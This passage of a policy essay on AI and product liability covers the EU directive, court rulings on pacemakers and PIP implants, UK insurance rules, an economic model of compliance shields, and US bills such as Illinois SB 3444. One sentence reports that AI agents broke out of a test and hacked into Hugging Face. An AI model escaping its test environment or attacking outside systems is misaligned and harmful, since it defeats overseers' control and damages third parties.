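Germany has since finished its legislation. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Other countries may also have finished theirs since the survey.

If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state.

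National laws will also differ slightly. For example, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

### Boston Scientific: a defective group

A patient with a pacemaker can't safely wait to find out whether it will fail. In 2005 the German company that imported Boston Scientific's pacemakers told doctors that a seal might gradually degrade and run the battery down early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). German health insurers sought to recover the cost of the replacement operations, although nobody had shown that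 the pacemakers being replaced were faulty.

In March 2015 the Court of Justice held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault, in a ruling quoted by the French law firm Soulier Avocats (2015). The Court's press release, *Cuando un aparato médico presenta un posible defecto* (2015), states that the maker must also pay to replace the device if that is necessary to restore the safety a person is entitled to expect. In a related case about implanted defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could stick, the Court left the German courts to decide whether turning off the switch would have been enough.

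The lawyers Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) considered the decision limited to life-sustaining medical devices with an increased risk of early failure, but thought national courts might apply it more widely. The new directive's preamble gives a slightly narrower version of the Court's rule, referring to a series in which one product has already proved defective, whereas the Court required only a potential defect.

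This reasoning applies easily to software. If the melanoma program is defective in one clinic, it is defective in every clinic that uses the same version. But each patient still has to show damage. If a remote update can correct an implant's software, surgery may be unnecessary, and a patient who has it anyway might be unable to recover the cost.

### Schmitt: when a certifier may have to pay

The directive doesn't make certifying bodies liable, so patients have to sue them under other national rules. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received breast implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed the manufacturer's quality system. The French manufacturer, PIP, had secretly used cheap industrial silicone and later became insolvent. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in about 10 years, always with notice. Schmitt claimed €40,000 and argued that PIP's delivery notes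 and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step needed to fulfill its obligations. The Court accepted that the certification rules were meant to protect patients, but held that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from a certifier.

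National courts have reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. In another PIP case in 2020, it held that a notified body can be liable to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

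A patient harmed by a gap in the specification has a weaker case against the certifier than the patients in the PIP case had, because PIP broke the rules. An examiner who correctly finds that the melanoma program meets its standard may have done everything the law requires. The patient's case would be stronger if the technical file contained the poor results for dark skin and the examiner ignored them. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, so there is no outside certifier to sue.

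### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive gives claimants little help against a hospital or employer that merely uses somebody else's AI system. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, or the system's failure to produce one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

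Claimants must therefore use national fault rules. These vary, but a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant broke a duty or failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the claimant a kind of harm the law recognizes. Some rules ease the burden of proof. German courts usually make a manufacturer disprove fault once the claimant has proved a defect, and EU discrimination law can require an employer to justify a decision that appears discriminatory.

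If a hospital relied on the melanoma program, the patient would have to show that a careful hospital would have checked the result and that the check would have led to earlier treatment. The certificate helps the hospital, since relying on a certified device is often reasonable, but it helps much less if someone had already published a warning about using the program on dark skin. Under the proposal, the patient would still have had to prove fault, but causation could have been easier to prove.

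### Britain: the insurer pays first

British product liability law still follows the 1985 directive. Under Section 4 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, a maker has a defense if the defect is attributable to compliance with a legal requirement. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, a judge held that ordinary compliance is not an automatic defense. Legal 500, a legal directory, contrasts this with *Pollard v Tesco* (2006), which shows that a product can fall short of a British standard without being defective.

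Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame, and can limit what it owes a policyholder who failed to install an update they knew was safety-critical. After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else liable for the accident, including the maker.

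Under this scheme, the insurer pays the victim first and argues with the maker about compliance afterward. If an automated car hits someone in circumstances that its safety standard didn't cover, the insurer still has to show a defect or negligence to recover the money from the maker. If it can't, drivers pay for the gap in the specification through their premiums, and the maker has less reason to correct it. But an insurer that handles many similar claims is more likely than one victim to notice a pattern, and it can better afford experts. The scheme has had little practical testing, because the government planned to complete its system for authorizing self-driving vehicles only in the second half of 2027.

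For other products, reform is at an early stage. The Law Commission recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. According to its *Product liability*, it opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that will close on 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to keep the existing defenses, with updates for digital products. Its provisional proposals also include a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases in which proof is exceptionally difficult. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act.

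Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. If it does, a patient injured by faulty downloaded software could have a clearer claim in Belfast than in London for some years.

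## Should compliance protect a developer from liability?

Texas courts start by presuming that a company isn't liable if its product met the relevant federal standard, while EU law gives the company a defense only if a legal requirement caused the defect. Legislators writing AI laws can copy either approach, or go further than Texas and make compliant developers immune. Economists have compared such choices since the 1980s. Their models don't settle which rule is best for AI, but they show which facts the choice depends on.

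### Two imperfect ways to control a risk

A regulator acts before anyone is hurt, by requiring precautions. Liability makes a company pay afterward, which gives it a reason to take precautions in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four factors that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** A company often knows more than a regulator about its product's risks and the cost of reducing them. This favors liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
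- **Ability to pay.** A company with $1 billion in assets has no more reason to fear a $10 billion judgment than a $1 billion one. This favors regulation.
- **Escape from suit.** Victims may not know what hurt them, or may be unable to prove it. This also favors regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with cases where somebody claims to have suffered harm, while a regulator has to check everyone. This usually favors liability.

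The first three factors can be expressed in one condition. Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces expected harm by Δh. By Learned Hand's formula, it is worth taking if c is less than Δh. The company will take it voluntarily if

c < m × Δh

where m is the amount the company expects to pay for each dollar of harm. If m is 1, the company's interest matches society's. If most victims never sue, m might be 0.2, and the company will skip precautions that are worth taking. If juries award far more than the harm, m might be 3, and the company will take precautions that cost more than they save. A complete shield sets m to zero, so the company has no financial reason, apart from its reputation, to do more than the rules require.

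In a companion article that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones has to set one standard for all of them. If liability also applies, the regulator can set a moderate minimum, and the more dangerous companies will have a reason to exceed it. Shavell therefore argued that compliance should not automatically end a company's liability.

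### A worked example

Suppose a product causes expected harm of $20 million. The regulator requires a precaution that costs $2 million and cuts the harm to $10 million. Only the developer knows of a further precaution, which costs $3 million and would cut the harm to $4 million.

If compliance shields the developer from liability, the developer takes only the required precaution, because the further one would save it nothing. The total cost to society is $12 million, made up of $2 million for the precaution and $10 million in harm. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it also takes the further precaution, which costs $3 million and saves it $6 million in damages. The total cost then falls to $9 million, made up of $5 million for the two precautions and $4 million in harm.

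Now suppose the further precaution costs $8 million and courts award three times the harm. The developer takes the precaution because doing so avoids 3 × 6 = $18 million in damages, although it prevents only $6 million of harm. Precautions and remaining harm then total 2 + 8 + 4 = $14 million, which is $2 million more than with the shield. Damages don't count in these totals because they only move money from the developer to the victims.

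| Further precaution costs | Rule | Precautions taken | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Shield | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| $3 million | Liability for the actual harm | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| $8 million | Shield | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| $8 million | Liability for three times the harm | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| $8 million | Liability for the actual harm | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The last row considerably weakens the argument for a shield. If damages equal the harm, the developer rightly skips the $8 million precaution, and the total is the same as with a shield. But the victims receive $10 million, which they would not get under a shield. The shield does better than liability in this example only because the damages are too high, and lawmakers could correct that by limiting them.

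The example also assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a court first has to find out about a precaution that only the developer knows of. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found that companies may take too little care or too much when they can't predict what a court will consider careful enough.

With the same numbers, the developer could take too little precaution or too much. Suppose it owes nothing if it takes the further precaution, but might have to pay for the remaining $10 million of harm if it doesn't. If it expects only a 25 percent chance that a court will find it negligent, its expected liability from skipping the precaution is $2.5 million. That is less than the precaution's $3 million cost, so it skips a precaution worth taking. With triple damages and a 30 percent chance, its expected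 liability is $9 million, so it buys even the $8 million precaution, which isn't worth taking.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson concluded that regulation can correct errors of this kind, so it can complement liability as well as replace it. A required minimum guarantees some care even when companies expect to escape a finding of negligence. They also found that the regulator should set this minimum lower than it would if there were no liability.

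Legal costs can reverse the first result. If lawyers, experts and courts cost as much as the damages, the total under liability rises from 9 to 13, compared with 12 under the shield. Legal costs that high are realistic. A 2005 RAND study of American asbestos litigation estimated that claimants received only about 42 cents of every dollar that defendants and insurers spent.

A developer also has to decide whether to sell the product at all. Suppose the product earns it $18 million before safety costs and benefits nobody else. With triple damages and the $8 million precaution, the developer expects to pay $22 million: $2 million for the required precaution, $8 million for the additional one, and $12 million in damages. It therefore withdraws the product, although selling it with a shield would have left society $6 million better off. But with a shield, the developer would also sell a product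 that earned only $5 million. It would make $3 million after paying for the required precaution, while its customers and bystanders suffered $10 million of harm.

### Certainty, expertise and inflated awards

Companies that invest in a new technology want to know in advance what the law requires. A jury decides that years later, when it already knows about the accident. Courts can also disagree about very similar facts, as they did over punitive damages in the two Florida Autopilot cases. A developer that could rely on a published standard would find it easier to plan, borrow and buy insurance.

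Whether compliance protects a developer from liability matters most to developers that cannot control how people use their product. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A small open-source developer could not pay for a large accident even if it were held liable.

A liability shield gives the company certainty by moving the risk to other people, who usually know even less about it. Insurance can also turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost while still compensating victims, though insurers may charge a great deal for risks they can't estimate. The need for certainty is therefore a stronger argument for a clear standard than for immunity, because companies could plan around a standard even if compliance were only good evidence in court.

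Supporters of a shield also argue that regulators make better decisions than juries. A jury sees one injured person and hears from experts each side hired. It doesn't see the people a different design would have hurt, or those who would have gone untreated if the product had been more expensive. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point about medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, writing that the patients who benefited from a device "are not represented in court". When the FDA has carefully weighed a device's risks against its benefits, a jury that reopens the question could easily make patients worse off.

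Expertise is a good reason to defer to a regulator only if the regulator applied it to the risk in dispute. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to do so, and the FDA judged oximeters by a pooled average. Most advanced AI models in the United States have no approval decision to defer to. Government testing before release is voluntary, and developers largely write their own safety policies.

The argument about inflated awards has the most support in the economic models. The award against Tesla in *Benavides*, about $243 million, is nearly six times the share of the losses that the jury attributed to the company. Lawsuits have also driven useful products off the market. In the 1980s, claims over the whooping cough vaccine left the United States with very few makers, and one of them estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

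But a high award in one case doesn't show that a company pays too much overall. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky explain that if only a third of victims win compensation, a court has to award three times the harm to make the company pay for all of it (m = 3 × 1/3 = 1 in the notation above). A patient who receives treatment late because of a biased oximeter will rarely learn why, so triple damages for the few who find out might still be too low. Juries seldom calculate awards this way, and lawmakers can reasonably limit punitive damages for companies that complied in good faith. Such a limit addresses excessive awards directly without reducing compensation.

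### Slow standards, private knowledge and unpaid victims

Protection from liability based on compliance is only as good as the standard, and standards change slowly. If compliance had ended liability, manufacturers and airlines could have avoided it for more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision by meeting the standard for the flawed version of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

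AI develops quickly, and rules have already failed to cover serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If a rule doesn't require a company to report such an incident, complying with that rule is a weak reason to excuse the company from liability for one.

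Supporters can answer that a liability shield should expire unless the regulator renews it, which would give the industry a reason to help keep standards current. This would help, but companies would also have a reason to press for early renewal on easy terms, so the regulator would need enough staff and independence to refuse.

The most serious objection to a shield is that the developer may know of dangers the regulator doesn't, which is why the shield does so much harm in the first version of the example. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test pilot who responded too slowly to the MCAS fault, and a shield would have given the company even less reason to act on that result.

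Lawmakers could protect companies from liability only if they disclose what they know. Disclosure helps if someone reads it and has the power to respond, but a company can bury an important result in thousands of pages. The condition could also discourage research, since a company that never looks for a problem has nothing to disclose. An oximeter maker that didn't compare accuracy by skin tone could honestly say that it knew of no bias. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the condition would have to include problems that a reasonably thorough company would have found, and courts would then face some of the same questions as in a negligence case.

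Finally, a liability shield leaves injured people to bear their own losses, which in the example means all $10 million of the remaining harm. Victims did not choose the standard and usually could not have protected themselves, while the developer could have spread the cost across its customers.

Liability often fails to compensate people too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues in a summary of a model bill that victims can't prove carelessness when design and safety decisions are hidden inside AI companies (Future of Life Institute (2026)). Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc (2026)) that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Shielding developers from liability would take little away from such victims,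 and a guaranteed payment from a fund could be worth more to them than the right to bring a lawsuit they would probably lose.

### From evidence to immunity

Lawmakers can give compliance several degrees of weight, and each affects the developer's incentives and the victims differently.

Most American courts treat compliance as **evidence only**, so a developer that complied can still be held liable. This gives the developer a reason to take the further precaution in the example. The drawback is that liability is harder to predict, although a judge can explain to the jury how closely the regulator examined the risk.

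**Rebuttable presumption.** The effect of a presumption like the one in Texas depends on how often plaintiffs rebut it. The $3 million precaution prevents $6 million of harm, so under strict liability the developer will take it only if it expects to pay for more than half the harm. If the presumption defeats most claims, the developer will skip the precaution, just as it would with full immunity. A fair version would let plaintiffs rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of an affordable precaution and didn't take it, and would give them access to the documents they need to show this.

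A damages cap that removes only excessive punitive damages can bring m back towards 1. A cap on compensation is more dangerous, especially for rare disasters. The $10 million of expected harm in the example might be a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The further precaution would reduce that chance to one in 2,500. If the law limits damages to $1 billion, the precaution lowers the developer's expected payments from $1 million to $400,000. The developer skips it because it costs $3 million and saves only $600,000.

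Congress can attach conditions to a cap on liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits what companies owe for the damage from many spills, but a company loses the limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule. Compliance thus lowers the most a company can owe, but the company is still liable up to that limit.

**Full immunity.** From 1996, Michigan protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from nearly all injury claims, unless they had misled or bribed the agency. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks, patients in other states could sue, but most of those in Michigan could not. The legislature repealed the law in 2023. Full immunity is simplest for companies and courts, but it gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent harm and leaves victims without compensation from them.

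A law can give makers immunity and compensate injured people from a fund, and Congress created such a scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986. An injured person must claim from a federal fund before suing, and doesn't have to prove to the fund that the vaccine was defective or the maker careless. For injuries on an official list that appear within a set time, the fund presumes that the vaccine was the cause. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. A claimant who rejects the result can still sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the law bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

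The fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A maker pays the same tax however safe its vaccine is, so the scheme compensates victims without rewarding safer designs. It relies on the FDA to press makers for safety. Payments can also be too low, since Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and never adjusted the cap for inflation.

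A fund may also compensate very few people. A separate program covers injuries from Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, whose makers have even broader immunity. By 2025, people had filed more than 13,000 Covid-19 claims with it, and it had paid only a few dozen.

The US nuclear scheme, which dates from 1957, is closer to a high cap on damages with guaranteed funding. Each operator must buy about $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove negligence. Operators owe nothing beyond the limit, although Congress has promised to consider further help. The limit could well be too low, since compensation for the Fukushima accident in Japan has been several times that amount.

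Each nuclear operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to care how they run their plants. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. The leading companies would fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for safety research. This would create better incentives than a flat tax, because the companies would be judging risks they understand. But there are only a few leading AI companies, compared with more than 90 American reactors, so the insurer would have fewer members to share a loss, and they could more easily agree on lenient standards.

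### What the AI proposals would do

American lawmakers have proposed both shields and stricter liability. The main proposals stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for "critical harms" | In a state Senate subcommittee in April; no later progress known |
| Illinois SB 315 | Creates no new right to sue; existing claims remain | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
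| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity when professionals use the AI system | Introduced in June 2025; no later progress known |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | New product liability claims | Introduced in September 2025; no later progress known |
| CLAIM Act (federal) | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft (federal) | Duty of care; limits on state laws | Talks stalled in late September; no agreed bill known |
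| White House relief | Less agency enforcement against companies that report incidents | Recommended to agencies in November 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and federal bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) is the clearest example of a compliance shield for AI. As introduced, the bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or used more than 10^26 operations in training. The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

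The bill would shield the developer from liability for such a harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report when it released the model. The bill also requires that the developer "adhered to" the protocol before the release, a condition that news reports often omit. It does not require the developer to keep following the protocol afterward. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a model that it runs itself, yet a developer could stop monitoring the day after release and keep its immunity, unless a court found this reckless.

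Even the requirement to follow the protocol has exceptions. A developer doesn't need a new protocol or report for a model if it reasonably foresees no material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. It can also qualify if it has written a similar protocol and either agrees to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreement must give the agency access to the models, but it doesn't have to let the agency reject one. Immunity under the Illinois bill also doesn't depend on the test results.

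The developer largely decides what goes in the protocol. The protocol must summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions, and state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could state that it won't use any. The bill sets no level of safety and doesn't require a regulator to approve the protocol. In the worked example, a developer that wrote its own standard could leave out even the $2 million precaution, which would raise the total cost from $12 million to $20 million. The exception for recklessness would discourage such an obvious omission, but a victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the danger and disregarded it.

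Oddly, the threshold for critical harm also means that a developer could be immune if its model seriously injured 100 people but would face ordinary liability if it injured 99. The best defense of this is that no company could pay for the largest disasters anyway. In Shavell's analysis, however, a company's inability to pay is a reason to regulate it or require insurance. The bill does neither, and it creates no fund for victims.

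OpenAI supported the bill, according to a Wired article reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said it had little chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois residents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An exemption described that way would probably have few supporters anywhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists a committee deadline of 24 April.

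Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent. The Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026) criticizes the law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. But it notes that people can still bring negligence and product liability claims, so the law is much better for victims than SB 3444 would have been. A developer will be able to show a jury a favorable audit, and a plaintiff may be able to use an unfavorable one. California and New York have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

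The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced, would give a developer narrower protection, covering cases where a professional such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer uses its system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about how the system works and performs, explain the system's limits to the professionals, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose the protection.

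The bill assumes that a well-informed professional can catch the system's mistakes. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI system has cited, but a doctor often can't tell that a program has missed a tumor. The published information may not help either, because the developer of the melanoma program in the European example could truthfully report its high overall score without revealing how badly it does on dark skin. The doctor would still face a malpractice claim, so the doctor's insurer could end up paying for a gap in the developer's testing, or the patient could if the doctor had been careful.

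The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes the opposite approach. It would let people sue in federal court for negligent design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which is skeptical of the bill. The bill prescribes no particular steps for developing AI, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A developer therefore could not gain protection by completing a set list of steps.

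The bill also addresses how hard it can be to explain why a learned system failed. A court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Companies that deploy an AI system could be liable if they modified or misused it, but could otherwise ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports. This would direct most claims to the company that can correct the model. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers now often use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies.

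Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue over harm that AI agents cause. In the example, this rule makes the developer take the $3 million precaution without a court needing to know about it. It could also lead to the $14 million outcome if juries awarded damages of several times the harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

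In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a broader bill. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that it would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send auditors to test the models. The government might be able to block an unsafe model's release, subject to court challenge. The negotiators had not published the bill's text as of mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

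The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those laws included injury claims, satisfying the commerce secretary might shield a developer from liability, even without an explicit provision saying so. If the ban covered only state safety rules, compliance with the federal duty would probably remain evidence. Everett and Gold reported on 29 September that the committee would not act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump has also suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. A separate draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would create a duty of care but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

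The Trump administration's position is mixed. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework, released early in 2026, that opposed holding developers responsible when other people misuse their systems. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a "liability shield" for AI companies and said they had to take responsibility for their products, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and other officials prefer liability to new rules, but that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough to substitute for new rules.

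In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process and told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In November, to encourage reporting, it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website.

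This relief rewards disclosure, so it eases the problem of private knowledge instead of worsening it. It resembles a long-standing aviation program in which pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. That program excludes accidents and crimes, and the AI relief needs similar limits. The task force's advice covers only action by agencies, so victims could still sue. Companies that mainly fear a report will become evidence in a lawsuit may therefore still be unwilling to report problems.

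### Conditions for a defensible shield

Lawmakers can judge any of these designs by four conditions.

1. **The regulator examined the risk.** It should have considered the particular hazard, had adequate evidence and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Protection should extend no further than that decision.
2. **The developer disclosed what it knew.** This includes failed tests, near misses and precautions it rejected, along with anything that a reasonably thorough search would have found. An injured person should be able to challenge the disclosure in court without waiting for the regulator to accuse the company of fraud.
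3. **Protection ends when new evidence arrives.** Credible evidence of a gap should start a short period in which the developer must correct the product, restrict it or warn users. If it does nothing, it should lose the shield for later injuries, even if the regulator has not yet revised the standard.
4. **Victims receive compensation.** If the developer doesn't pay, an insurer or fund should, without making victims prove fault. Developers with worse safety records should contribute more.

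Existing schemes and AI proposals compare as follows:

| Shield | Regulator examined the risk | Developer must disclose what it knows | Protection ends with new evidence | Victims receive compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Yes | Largely | Only if the FDA acts | Yes, within limits |
| Devices with premarket approval | Yes | Largely | Only if the FDA acts | No |
| RISE Act | No | Partly | Partly | No |
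| Illinois SB 3444 | No | Partly | No | No |

The vaccine scheme comes closest to meeting the conditions, falling short mainly on the third. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is a useful model for that condition, although it requires the developer only to update its documents, not to correct the product. Illinois SB 3444 would give developers the broadest protection and require the least of them in return.

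If a regulator has examined the risk and the developer has disclosed what it knew, a rebuttable presumption or a limit on punitive damages is reasonable. Immunity should require all four conditions, because it removes both the developer's incentive to do more and the victim's main source of compensation. No American agency yet examines advanced AI models closely enough to meet the first condition, so for now courts should treat compliance as evidence and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.
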